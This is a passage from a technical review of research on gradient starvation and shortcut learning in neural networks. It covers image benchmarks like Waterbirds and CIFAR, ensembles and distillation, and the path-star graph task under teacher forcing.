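They also tested small image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, after perturbing each test image slightly in the direction that most confused the network. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the perturbed images from 30.1% to 67.7% and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged (92.8% and 92.9%). On the harder CIFAR-100, the gain was smaller, from 14.3% to 24.9%. These networks had wider margins around the images, but nobody checked which additional features, if any, the networks had learned.

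All these figures were obtained with settings chosen using the kind of data used for testing. For the coloured digits, the experimenters chose the settings by looking at test accuracy, which the plain-language account calls cheating but justifies as a way to probe what the network can learn. The settings they found switched the penalty on at step 450, about when the network began to overfit, and they suggest that watching for overfitting might allow tuning without the test set. For CelebA, they chose the settings that gave the best accuracy on the worst-performing group. The experiments show that a penalty on confidence can change what a network relies on, but they don't show that someone who didn't already know the shortcut would have found the right penalty.

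The theory covers only two classes, a pair of features and a linearized network, although the experiments used ordinary networks. Linearization matters most for interpreting the result, because a linearized network cannot build new features. Its $\Phi$ stays as it was at the start, so training can only change how strongly the network responds to the features already there. Even in the theory that formalized gradient starvation, then, the starved feature is present but underused, which is also the main objection to the stronger reading of the experiments.

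### Missing or unused

A network may fail on cats in normal light because none of its layers represent whiskers, or because its last layer ignores that information. To find out which, researchers use decoding. They freeze the trained network, record the activity of an inner layer, and train a linear classifier to predict the feature from that activity. If the classifier succeeds, the layer contains the information, whether or not the network uses it.

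Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, asked this about Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the standard version, the background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images (all but 240 of 4,795). They trained networks on several versions of the data and tested each network on full images and on birds against plain grey. The scores are for the group on which the network did worst.

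| Training images | Test on full images | Test on birds against grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds against grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network in the third row was trained on Waterbirds images that never showed a bird on the wrong background, and it failed on most of the test images in its worst group. Yet when the background was removed, it recognized the birds nearly as well as the network trained on birds against grey. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a full image is roughly the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone. The network therefore failed when the background's contribution outweighed the bird's.

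The network in the last row, trained on birds against a grey background, could not have learned from the Waterbirds images that water goes with waterbirds, yet it scored only 75.2% on full images. Part of the drop in the standard version may therefore come from background clutter, or from a reliance on backgrounds learned in earlier training on other photographs.

If the problem is in the last layer, retraining that layer should fix it. Kirichenko and colleagues propose this under the name deep feature reweighting. They keep the rest of the network and fit a new last layer on a small set of images in which background and bird are unrelated, which amounts to logistic regression. They report that this matches or beats much more elaborate methods on the standard tests. It works considerably better when the new layer is fitted on held-out images than on images the network has already trained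 on.

Pretraining may explain some of this result. The Waterbirds networks had already learned to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that includes many kinds of birds. They may therefore have had a bird detector before training on Waterbirds began, in which case that training only had to preserve it. This makes the 94.0% weak evidence about gradient starvation, which concerns features a network has yet to learn.

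The stronger evidence in the same work comes from networks without pretraining. It uses "Dominoes" datasets, in which each image has two halves. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which are very easy to tell apart. The bottom half shows a handwritten 7 or 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck, which are harder to tell apart. The bottom half always determines the label, and the top half agrees with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

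When the halves always agreed in training, the networks relied entirely on the top half and scored 0% on the worst group of mismatched test images. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to the activity of the last convolutional layer, using images in which the halves were unrelated. The classifier could still distinguish 7s from 9s and coats from dresses with high accuracy, but not cars from trucks. When 1% of the training images had mismatched halves, it could identify the bottom half in all three datasets, almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom halves alone.

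So pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. But decoding failed only in the case most like the chess book with the red arrows, where a perfect shortcut sat beside a much harder feature and the network had not learned that feature in pretraining. Earlier work had used the same images to argue that networks ignore complex features altogether, but it had looked only at perfect shortcuts and at the networks' own answers. Its conclusion still largely holds for the hardest pairing.

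In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) also started from untrained networks. They drew images of ten shapes in ten colours and ten textures, and trained networks on tasks in which two of the three properties predicted the label perfectly. Then they decoded each property from several layers. One property in each pair was always much easier to decode than the other, with colour easier than shape and shape easier than texture. When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained network, but shape was less decodable from some layers than before training.

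Starvation alone does not explain that last finding, because a feature that receives no gradient should stay as it was at the start, and here training made it worse. Perhaps the weights that carried some information about shape changed to help the network use colour, or the weight decay in these runs shrank them, but the experiment does not separate these possibilities. In related experiments on strings of bits, Hermann and Lampinen report that an easy feature can even suppress a harder one that predicts the label better.

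They also found that colour was perfectly decodable from the upper layers of networks with random weights, before any training, and that shape and texture were decodable well above chance. The trained networks preferred these properties in the same order as their decodability before training. Decoding a feature from a trained network therefore does not prove that the network learned it, and such studies should at least include a comparison with an untrained network. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a broadly similar additional baseline for the Dominoes images and concluded that what their networks had learned about the bottom half was not trivial.

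The two works suggest that starved features are often present but underused, particularly after pretraining or when a few examples contradict the shortcut. They also suggest that a feature can be nearly absent when the shortcut is perfectly predictive and the feature is hard to learn.

### A proof for XOR

A proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, explains the difference between 99% and 100% agreement. Their network reads a string of $d$ values, each $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, positive when they differ and negative when they agree, so neither is useful without the other. The third value is the shortcut. It equals the label on most examples and has the opposite sign on the exceptions, which make up a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples. The remaining values are noise.

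Most earlier theory of shortcuts, including 2025 work by Roy and colleagues, covers networks whose features stay fixed. LaBonte and Muthukumar instead analyse a network with one hidden layer. They train both layers in the ordinary way, using cross-entropy without weight decay and fresh examples at every step.

They prove that learning goes through distinct phases when exceptions are very rare. First, the hidden units' weights on the shortcut align with the units' output weights. The shortcut then grows exponentially. The XOR feature grows at a comparable rate during this period, but from a much smaller start, because a single value correlates with the label from the first step, while a pair of values gives almost no usable signal until some unit already responds to both. At this stage the shortcut is larger than the XOR feature but has not yet slowed that feature's growth.

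Starvation begins in the last and longest phase. The shortcut has given the ordinary examples a comfortable margin $\bar\gamma$, and the main term in the growth of the XOR feature now carries a factor of about

$$e^{-\bar\gamma} ,$$

which is roughly the residual on those examples. The margin keeps rising, so the factor keeps shrinking. Here the gradient does fade during training, in a network that can build its own features, and the fading is what keeps the second feature small. The theorem about the optimum with weight decay could not establish this.

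Earlier work had shown how many examples such a network needs to learn XOR when no shortcut is present. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that with about that many examples, or even more when the initial weights are very small, the network approaches 100% accuracy on ordinary examples and 0% on exceptions. Their result does not rule out the network learning XOR with more examples. The proof also requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than $1/\log d$ as the strings get longer.

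With a fixed share of exceptions, the shortcut limits itself. Each exception gives the wrong answer with growing confidence, so its residual approaches 1 while the residuals on ordinary examples approach 0. The total push from the exceptions against the shortcut balances the push from everything else at a margin of

$$\gamma^{*} = \log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda} ,$$

which is 4.6 when 1% of examples are exceptions and 2.2 when 10% are. Beyond this margin the shortcut would shrink. The exceptions oppose the shortcut, but they favour XOR just as ordinary examples do, so XOR continues to receive gradient from both.

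For a simplified network with a single hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the XOR weight then grows exponentially at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma^{*}$. If it starts at 0.001, it catches up with the shortcut at a time of about 18 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 84 when 1% are, and 570 when 0.1% are. With no exceptions, the rate is zero. A few exceptions therefore make starvation temporary rather than permanent, though it may still last a very long time. The Dominoes networks fit this pattern, since a mismatch in 1% of the images was enough to make even the cars and trucks decodable.

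The calculation leaves out most of what happens in a real network, and LaBonte and Muthukumar call their evidence for this case preliminary. Their simulations, with strings of 100 values and ten hidden units, agree with the calculation. When exceptions were common enough, several units learned the XOR feature after about 500 steps. The shortcut remained in other units, so the network ended up with two separate subnetworks, one for each way of getting the answer. The XOR subnetwork was larger when exceptions were more common.

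LaBonte and Muthukumar suggest that retraining the last layer works because of this separation, which lets the new layer increase the weights on the units that carry XOR and reduce the weights on the others. If exceptions are so rare that XOR never grows, a new last layer would have little XOR signal to amplify.

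## Images with several sufficient features: one network learns some of them

In the cases so far, the feature a network neglected was predictably the one that was rarer, weaker or harder to learn. In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) study what they call multi-view data, in which each class has two features of similar strength and either is enough to identify it. A network trained on such data typically learns only one of the two features, and which one depends on its random starting weights. They give the example of a car, which a network can recognize in a photograph by its headlights, wheels or windows. Most photographs show all of these, but one taken from the front may not show the wheels.

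### One feature per class

The simplest version has two classes. Features $v_1$ and $v_2$ belong to class 1, and $v_3$ and $v_4$ belong to class 2. In each class, 80% of the images contain both of the class's features, 10% contain only the first, and 10% contain only the second. Every image also contains one of the other class's features at a tenth of full strength, just as a car's headlight can look a little like a cat's eye.

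A network trained with cross-entropy quickly learns one feature for each class, say $v_1$ and $v_4$. It then correctly classifies all the images that contain both features of their class and half of those that contain only one, or 90% of all images. As their margins grow, these images contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

The other 10% of images contain only $v_2$ or only $v_3$. The network has not fitted them yet, so their residuals are still large and still push it towards the missing features. Shrinking residuals on the first 90% therefore can't fully explain why the network fails to learn those features. Allen-Zhu and Li argue that too few of these images remain. Each image also contains its own random noise, and the network can fit a small number of images by memorizing their noise before their combined push towards $v_2$ or $v_3$ has much effect. Training accuracy reaches 100%,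 but the memorized noise is useless on new images, so test accuracy stays at 90%.

A small share of exceptions was more helpful in LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task. Their network saw fresh examples at every step, so it had no fixed set of exceptions to memorize, which may explain the difference.

### How the starting weights pick the winner

In the one-layer example with a strong and a weak feature, the speed at which a weight changed did not depend on its current size, so a small head start stayed small. The network in Allen-Zhu and Li's theorem amplifies head starts. When a hidden unit is only slightly aligned with a feature, its response is proportional to the fourth power of the alignment, so the gradient is proportional to the third power. Write $a$ for the alignment of the best-placed unit and $S$ for how strongly and how often the feature appears in the training images. Early in training,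 while the residuals are still large, the growth is roughly

$$\frac{da}{dt} = S\,a^{3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{1}{a(t)^2} = \frac{1}{a(0)^2} - 2St .$$

Suppose both features have $S = 1$, and their best-placed units start at alignments of 0.011 and 0.010. When the first alignment reaches 1, the second has only reached 0.024, so an initial difference of 10% has grown to a factor of about forty. By then the network can classify the images that contain both features, so the residuals on those images shrink and the second alignment stays far below the first.

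Chance matters even when one feature is stronger than another. Alignment takes off at about time $1/(2S\,a(0)^2)$, so the feature with the larger $S\,a(0)^2$ wins. If one feature's $S$ is 21% larger, the other still wins if its best unit starts more than 10% better aligned. The proof uses the same condition, with a small margin, to show that the weaker feature always has some chance of winning.

This differs from the theorem on coupled features, where the loss has a single optimum and the same feature dominates from every starting point. In that case, ten networks trained from different random starts all fail to learn the same feature, and averaging their outputs doesn't correct this. If each network is instead equally likely to learn either of two features, independently of the others, the chance that all ten learn the same one for a given class is 1 in 512.

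The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer that looks at an image patch by patch. It assumes many classes, features that point in unrelated directions, correct labels, and that images with only one of their class's features are rare. In the main version, a training set with $k$ classes contains about $k^{0.2}$ of these single-feature images per class, or about four when there are a thousand classes. If $\mu$ is the share of single-feature images, the trained network fits all its training data and has a test error between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$. The 80/10/10 example follows the same pattern, with $\mu = 0.2$ and an error of 0.1, but the main theorem doesn't cover it. The analysis leaves out weight decay, although Allen-Zhu and Li say a moderate amount would not change the result. With more single-feature images per class, or fewer opportunities to memorize, a network might well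 learn both features.

Newer theory still builds on this result. *Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) restates it as nearly 50% accuracy on test images that contain only one of their class's features.

### How soft labels restore the gradient

An ensemble averages the outputs of separately trained networks. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, an ensemble of a modest number of networks covers nearly all the features, and its test error falls to at most $0.001\mu$. They also prove that a single network can reach the same bound through distillation, which means training it to match the ensemble's probabilities on the same training images. These probabilities, called soft labels, might be "90% cat, 10% car" for an image whose true label is "cat".

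With soft labels, the residual is the difference between the ensemble's probability and the student network's, so it can be nonzero even when the student already gives the right answer.

Suppose an image of class 1 contains $v_1$ and $v_2$, plus a faint trace of $v_3$. The ensemble has learned all four features, and its scores for the two classes are in the ratio 2 to 0.1. A student that has learned $v_1$ and $v_4$ but not $v_3$ gives scores in the ratio 2 to 0. If we treat these numbers as logits, the ensemble gives class 2 a probability of 0.130 and the student gives it 0.119, a gap of 0.011. Training on the true label would lower the student's probability for class 2 further, whereas training on the soft label raises it until the student matches the ensemble.

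Becoming less confident in general could close this gap, but it would worsen the student's match on other images of class 1 that contain a faint trace of $v_4$, which the student already detects. To match both kinds of image without memorizing them, the student has to learn $v_3$. It therefore learns the missing feature of class 2 from images of class 1. Spectral decoupling also gives the logits a finite target, but that target is about the same for every image, whereas a soft label depends on what the image contains.

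In self-distillation, the teacher is a single network with the same architecture as the student. If the two features are about equally strong, two networks learn different features in about half the classes. A student that keeps its own features and adds the teacher's has therefore learned both features in about half the classes. Its error falls from about $\mu/2$ to about $\mu/4$. In the 80/10/10 example, test accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%.

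### Ten networks trained separately or together

Allen-Zhu and Li tested these predictions on CIFAR-100 with ResNets, a standard type of image network. The table gives test accuracy for two 28-layer ResNets, one twice the standard width and the other ten times.

| Training method | ResNet-28-2 | ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 76.38% | 81.51% |
| Ten networks trained separately, outputs averaged | 81.13% | 84.69% |
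| Several networks trained jointly as a sum | 73.18% (ten) | 81.83% (four) |
| One network distilled from the ensemble | 79.03% | 83.81% |
| One self-distilled network | 78.12% | 83.56% |

The joint-training result bears most directly on starvation. The ten narrow networks trained as a sum did worse than a single network, even though they had as many weights as the ensemble and started from ten different random points. This is evidence against the idea that a network misses features because it lacks the capacity to learn them, since a larger network should then learn more of them.

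The residuals may explain the difference. Each network in the ensemble has its own residual on every image, so it keeps learning until it fits the data by itself. Networks trained as a sum share one residual per image, which shrinks for all ten as soon as their combined output is correct. The sum has more hidden units that could learn either feature, but the feature learned first still removes the gradient for the other. Limited capacity does not explain the theorem's result for a single network either, since two hidden units per class would be enough to represent both features and the result holds with up to $k$.

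This explains why joint training fails to help, but not why accuracy fell by three points. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings they had used for single networks, and averaging ten outputs divides the gradient that reaches each network by ten. Badly chosen settings may therefore account for some of the drop. The wide networks did slightly better when trained jointly than alone.

The single wide network scored 81.51%, slightly more than the ensemble of ten narrow ones. Averaging ten wide networks still added another 3.2 points. A larger network may learn better features, but these results give little reason to think that spare capacity alone makes it learn the redundant ones.

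The joint-training result reverses for linearized networks, whose features stay fixed during training. In one CIFAR-100 comparison, a single linearized network scored 31.90%, an ensemble of ten scored 38.32%, and ten trained jointly scored 41.47%. The combined model gains from having more ready-made features. Distilling the ensemble into one linearized network gave 31.38%, no better than training it alone. These differences are a good reason not to rely on linearized theory to predict how ordinary networks respond to these remedies.

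### Evidence that the networks learn different features

An ensemble can improve accuracy for other reasons, so the table doesn't prove that the ResNets had learned different features. Allen-Zhu and Li give further evidence. They made heat maps for ten ResNets on pictures of cars, and different networks relied on different parts of the car. Averaging ten distilled students raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, compared with 4.8 for ten ordinary networks, as one would expect if each student had already learned most of the ensemble's features. On artificial data without a multi-view structure, ensembles barely helped.

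Another experiment tested whether real images contain redundant features. Allen-Zhu and Li divided the output channels of a middle ResNet layer into eight groups and trained a new network on each. In one version, single-network accuracy fell from 76.1% to 69.2%, but ensemble accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. They call this strong evidence of multiple views. However, the eight networks together still had access to every channel, so the ensemble's small drop is not very surprising. When Allen-Zhu and Li instead averaged the channels in groups of eight, the ensemble's accuracy fell to 72.9%.

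In *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022) challenge the multi-view explanation. They argue that if each student adds its own features to its teacher's, repeated self-distillation should produce better and better students. They ran three rounds on CIFAR-10 with two architectures and three ways of weighting the true labels against the teacher's. One ResNet's accuracy went from 95.57% to 95.80% after the first round, then to 95.58% and 95.62%. In the second round, accuracy fell in all six setups without extra data augmentation (random alterations of the training images), but rose in three of the six with it.

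The effects are tiny, since there is little room for improvement above 95%. If each round covered half of the remaining gaps, the second gain for that ResNet would be only about a tenth of a point, similar to the variation between runs. Still, a fall in all six setups is hard to explain if students steadily accumulate features. Allen-Zhu and Li had already found that repeated rounds add very little, and their theorem covers only one round. Pham and colleagues also found that students' outputs became more like their teachers' with each round. Perhaps a student that learns its teacher's features first has little residual left to learn its own. That would be another case of starvation, but neither paper tests this.

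Their second objection is that the ensemble always outperforms the student distilled from it. This counts against the idealized theorem, in which the student catches up, but not against the basic mechanism. In the ResNet-28-2 results, the student recovered a little over half of the ensemble's advantage, so it could have learned only some of the missing features.

Pham and colleagues propose instead that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, meaning settings of the weights where small changes barely raise the loss. Their results are mixed. On CIFAR-10, the students reached flatter minima than networks trained with a method designed to find them, but were less accurate. On house-number photographs, the first student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%), but its minimum was slightly less flat.

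More recent evidence comes from language models. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) and measured their loss on new text. Extrapolating from four model sizes, they estimated that a single model's loss would approach 3.43 as the model grew, even with up to about thirty times the usual weight decay. For ensembles of 300-million-parameter models, the estimated limit was 3.34, and an ensemble of three had a loss below 3.43. Distilling an ensemble of eight models into one model the size of a single member kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. Ensembles of 150-million-parameter models did not beat the single-model limit.

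As with the ResNets, enlarging one network did not fully replace training several separately. Kim and colleagues cite multi-view data as a possible explanation, but a lower loss is weak evidence for it because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, averaging can reduce cross-entropy even when the models have learned nothing useful. Kim and colleagues also found that changing only the order of the training data gave most of the benefit of an ensemble. The multi-view theorem can't explain this, because its networks train on the whole dataset at every step and differ only in their starting weights.

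Du, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Multi-Modal Learning with Uni-Modal Teachers*, looked more directly at what a network had learned. They trained it to identify sounds from video clips, with one part processing the audio and another the images. The combined network reached 99.9% training accuracy. They then decoded the type of sound from each part separately. The table gives the test accuracy.

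| Training method | Audio part | Video part |
|---|---|---|
| Each part trained alone | 46.0% | 23.78% |
| Both trained jointly | 43.48% | 15.86% |
| Joint, with an audio-only teacher | 46.28% | 8.96% |
| Joint, with a video-only teacher | 40.76% | 24.5% |
| Joint, with both teachers | 46.66% | 24.84% |

The video part could learn much more than it did in joint training. Strengthening either part with a teacher weakened the other, which is close to a direct demonstration of starvation in an ordinary deep network. The teachers helped by giving each part a target for its internal activity, so it kept receiving a gradient when the combined answer was already right. With both teachers, the whole network's accuracy rose from 49.46% to 53.46%.

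Here, though, the network learned audio because it was the more informative source, not by chance. Du and colleagues adapted the multi-view theory to cases where networks usually learn the same source. A second network trained the same way should then have much the same weakness as the first, which would make it a poor teacher. Self-distilling the combined network raised accuracy only to 49.86%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs.

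## Path-finding on star-shaped graphs: an easy shortcut removes the training signal

In the video clips that Du and colleagues used, audio and images competed for one residual, and both came from the input. A language model can lose its training signal differently, because it receives part of the correct answer as input during training.

Language models write an answer one token at a time, predicting each token from the question and the tokens before it. They are usually trained with teacher forcing, which means that the earlier tokens they receive during training come from the correct answer rather than from their own predictions. This keeps an early mistake from spoiling later predictions and lets the model train on every position of a text at once. It also makes some tokens far easier to predict. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task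 in which teacher forcing has this effect on every token of the answer except one.

### One lookup per node

In the path-star task, several paths of equal length leave one central node. The model receives a list of the edges in random order, the name of the centre, and the name of a goal at the end of one path. It must output the path from the centre to the goal. A small example comes from Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. Three paths leave node 4:

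- 4 → 9 → 1 → 3
- 4 → 8 → 2 → 7
- 4 → 5 → 10 → 6

The model reads the nine edges in a jumbled order (say 2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 10→6, 4→8, 9→1, 5→10, 8→2, 4→9) and then the query "from 4 to 7". The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The simplest solution works backward from the goal. The only edge into 7 comes from 2, and the only edge into 2 comes from 8. Node 8 is next to the centre, so the path must begin 4, 8.

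Under teacher forcing, the model needs this backward search only to predict the second token, 8, because three edges begin with 4. It can copy the first token, 4, from the query. When it predicts the third token, its input already contains the correct 8, and only one edge in the list begins with 8, so it can look up the next node, 2, without using the goal. It can then find 7 by the same lookup on 2.

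Bachmann and Nagarajan call the shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Unlike a shortcut based on colour or background, this one never fails when the model is given the correct previous node, so even unlimited training data would contain no counterexample. It fails only when the model writes an answer by itself and has to guess the first node.

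### A large error that teaches little

Once the model can do the lookup, the residuals on the later tokens shrink and those tokens stop contributing to the gradient, so only the first node is left to train the backward search. Without the lookup, the later tokens would train that search in steps. For example, a model that had to predict the 2 without seeing the 8 could get it by looking one step back from the goal, which is the first half of finding the 8.

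A model that picks among the three neighbours at random gives the correct one a probability of 1/3, which leaves a large residual of 0.67 on that node and a loss of $\log 3$, or about 1.1. In ordinary starvation by a stronger feature, the residual on the whole example fades, whereas here the signal disappears token by token and the overall loss can stay well above zero.

The remaining error is hard to learn from because a partly correct search does not reduce it. If the network has found the right operation for only one step of the backward search, the search ends at an unrelated node and the network's guesses are no better than before. With $C$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $C^l$ combinations, and only the fully correct one improves the answer. With ten candidates per step, four steps give 10,000 combinations and ten steps give ten billion. Bachmann and Nagarajan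 conclude that learning the search from the first node alone may take time exponential in the length of the path.

They list several exceptions. Short paths leave few combinations to try, and a model may already have learned such searches in earlier training. The path-star task also repeats the same operation at every step, so a learner that favoured repetition would need to try only $C$ candidates. They present the argument as conceptual and do not formally prove that gradient descent has to search this way. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) relates the failure to the difficulty of learning parity, which extends XOR to longer strings. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR task, a pair of values gave almost no usable signal until some unit responded to both, and a longer chain of steps makes this problem worse.

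### Chance accuracy, and two ways to change it

In each run, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with node names drawn from a set of 100. They tested a small transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) trained from scratch, GPT-2 large (a 2019 model already trained on ordinary text), and Mamba, a recurrent network. They aimed for perfect accuracy on the training graphs and trained the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data, in case the right solution appeared late. It did not appear, even though they used weight decay.

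On new graphs of the same shape, the models' accuracy was about $1/d$ for $d$ paths. The small transformer scored 49.8% with two paths, 19.1% with five and 8.1% with ten. To check that the models relied on the lookup, Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random neighbour of the centre as the first node. The models then followed that path to its end on 96% to 100% of graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. The exception was graphs with twenty paths, which the models struggled to fit even in training.

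Guessing the first node can't produce perfect training accuracy, so the model must have reached it some other way. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) describes two stages: the model learns the lookup, then memorizes the first node of each training graph. This memorization eventually eliminates the last large residual but doesn't help on new graphs, much like the memorized image noise in Allen-Zhu and Li's account.

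Two interventions test this explanation. The first replaces the correct prefix with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict every node from the graph and the query alone. The second keeps teacher forcing but reverses the answer, so the model starts at the goal and can find each node with a single lookup. A third experiment keeps only the first node of the answer. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 large, and path lengths include the centre.

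| Graph | Ordinary training | First node only | Prefix hidden | Path reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 50.2% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 50.4% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 18.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 10.4% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 3.5% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Reversal worked almost everywhere. Only the two models trained from scratch failed, and only on graphs with twenty paths.

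Hiding the prefix was much less reliable. GPT-2 large failed on the graphs with the longest paths and on those with the most paths, the small transformer succeeded only on graphs with two paths of five nodes, and Mamba never succeeded. In most of these failures, the models could not fit even the training data. Where the method worked, accuracy rose first on the nodes nearest the goal, which suggests the model learned the search backwards, one step at a time.

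The first-node column shows that the first node is just as hard when the rest of the answer is removed. There is then no lookup to learn, so damage from learning the lookup doesn't explain the difficulty. In the two-moons task, the network learned the neglected feature when the easy one was no longer enough. Here, removing the easy tokens doesn't help, because the network needs to be trained to predict them without the inputs that make them easy.

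### Whether the shortcut is to blame

Frydenlund reproduced the failure with two million graphs, then varied how the model received them. No run succeeded with small left-to-right transformers and fully shuffled edges. An encoder-decoder model did better. Its encoder, which reads the graph, can combine information from any two positions, whereas a left-to-right model can pass information only forwards. After Frydenlund added copies of each training graph with different goals, 5 of 11 runs on graphs with three paths learned the task under ordinary teacher forcing.

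The copies seem to help because the training data is sparse. Two paths of five nodes, with names drawn from 100, allow about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of graph and goal. The training data will almost never contain the same graph with two different goals, so a model can fit it using coincidences unrelated to the goal. Some of the original difficulty therefore came from overfitting and edge order, and teacher forcing did not always prevent learning.

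In a follow-up, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, got left-to-right transformers to learn the task as well. The unmodified task still defeated them after 100 million freshly generated examples, even on graphs of only nine nodes, which supports the claim that more data would not help. Several changes to the training made small graphs learnable:

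- hiding or scrambling only some of the correct prefix
- training the model to rank all the remaining nodes of the path at each step
- training on graphs whose paths branch
- allowing any node on the path to be the goal
- mixing paths of different lengths

The last two are the most informative because they leave the lookup fully available. In the small graph, a varied goal would add queries such as "from 4 to 2". The answer is 4, 8, 2, and finding the 8 takes one backward lookup instead of two. A model can learn this easier version and then extend it. Frydenlund concludes that the original task is hard because it contains no easier versions of itself, and that the task can be made learnable without blocking the shortcut.

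This is close to Bachmann and Nagarajan's position. They also argue that the damage comes from lost supervision, and the later nodes would have supplied these easier versions if the lookup had not made them trivial. They and Frydenlund disagree mainly about how far the result extends. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that teacher forcing could similarly keep a model from learning to plan the plot of a story. Frydenlund doubts this because small changes to the task are enough to remove the failure.

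Frydenlund also questions whether planning is the difficult part. In one variant, the model first had to list each path's first and last nodes as a pair. It learned to identify both sets of nodes but usually could not pair them, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Pairing them requires only following edges, not choosing between paths. However, none of the successful changes worked well with longer or more numerous paths, so they don't show that ordinary training can handle larger searches.

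### Putting the lost targets back

Other researchers have restored the signal by having the model predict later nodes before the first one. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this by copying a later stretch of each path in the training data and inserting it before the first node, between special markers. In the small graph, the training answer might become 4, [2], 8, 2, 7. The inserted 2 is one lookup back from the goal, and the 8 is one lookup back from the 2, so each step of the search has its own target.

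On graphs with five-node paths, accuracy rose from 50%, 20% and 5% (for two, five and twenty paths) to 100%, even when the trained model answered without the inserted nodes. On graphs with two ten-node paths, accuracy stayed close to chance when the model answered this way, but reached 91% when it first wrote its own intermediate stretch.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, kept the data unchanged and added a second output that predicts the token after next. On graphs with two paths of five nodes, accuracy stayed at 50% under ordinary training however much data they used, but reached 100% with the extra output and 500,000 examples. On trees that branch at every node, where the lookup no longer identifies the next node, ordinary training made progress. The extra output still did better in most settings, so its benefit can't come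 only from blocking the shortcut.

They give a proof for a simplified two-layer transformer on a graph with two paths of three nodes. The input ends with the goal and then the centre, and the model must output the node between them. The first layer must retrieve the goal from the position just before the centre, and the second must find the goal in the edge list and return the node just before it. At the start of training, however, the second layer averages over all positions. The correct node appears in the edge list but never in the position that holds the goal, so the gradient pushes the first layer away from the goal. The extra output reads the first layer directly and has the goal as its target, so its gradient pushes the first layer toward it.

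In this model the gradient from the first node is misleading rather than faint, which no theory based on shrinking residuals would predict. But the proof relies on a simplified network with several weights fixed, and on paths so short that Bachmann and Nagarajan expect an ordinary network to learn them easily. It probably doesn't explain the whole failure on longer paths. Huang and colleagues, however, found the same backward pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer trained with extra outputs on graphs with five paths of five nodes each.

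*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports that several methods that add extra targets made models consistently worse at predicting the next token. Another approach lets the model choose the order in which it fills in the answer, as diffusion language models do. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) found that such models could solve graphs with five paths of five nodes almost perfectly by working back from the goal, although in some runs they never learned that order. The left-to-right model used for comparison memorized its training data and did no better than chance.

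### How long a search a network can find

If the first node requires an all-or-nothing search, networks trained on that node alone should learn short paths and then fail abruptly as the paths get longer. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this in *The Depth Ceiling*, using paths of one fixed length at a time. A small transformer learned the task when the paths had three nodes beyond the centre but failed at four, the shortest length in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments. More layers or a wider network did not help.

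Much larger models got only a little further. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on the task, reached five nodes beyond the centre. GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, reached seven, though Xu and colleagues could test it only with solved examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. These limits are generous, since a model was counted as reaching a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths.

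The large models could carry out longer searches than they could learn through direct training. Models trained on five nodes beyond the centre still beat chance on paths of up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never did. When Xu and colleagues instead trained a model to write out each backward step, it solved paths of twenty after only 20 weight updates. They also cite earlier work in which small transformers, trained on a mixture of short and long searches, learned to look at least 15 steps ahead without writing out any steps. That fits Frydenlund's explanation well, because the mixture includes easier versions of the problem that are missing when all the training paths have the same length.

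## Digits with two redundant cues: when a network learns both

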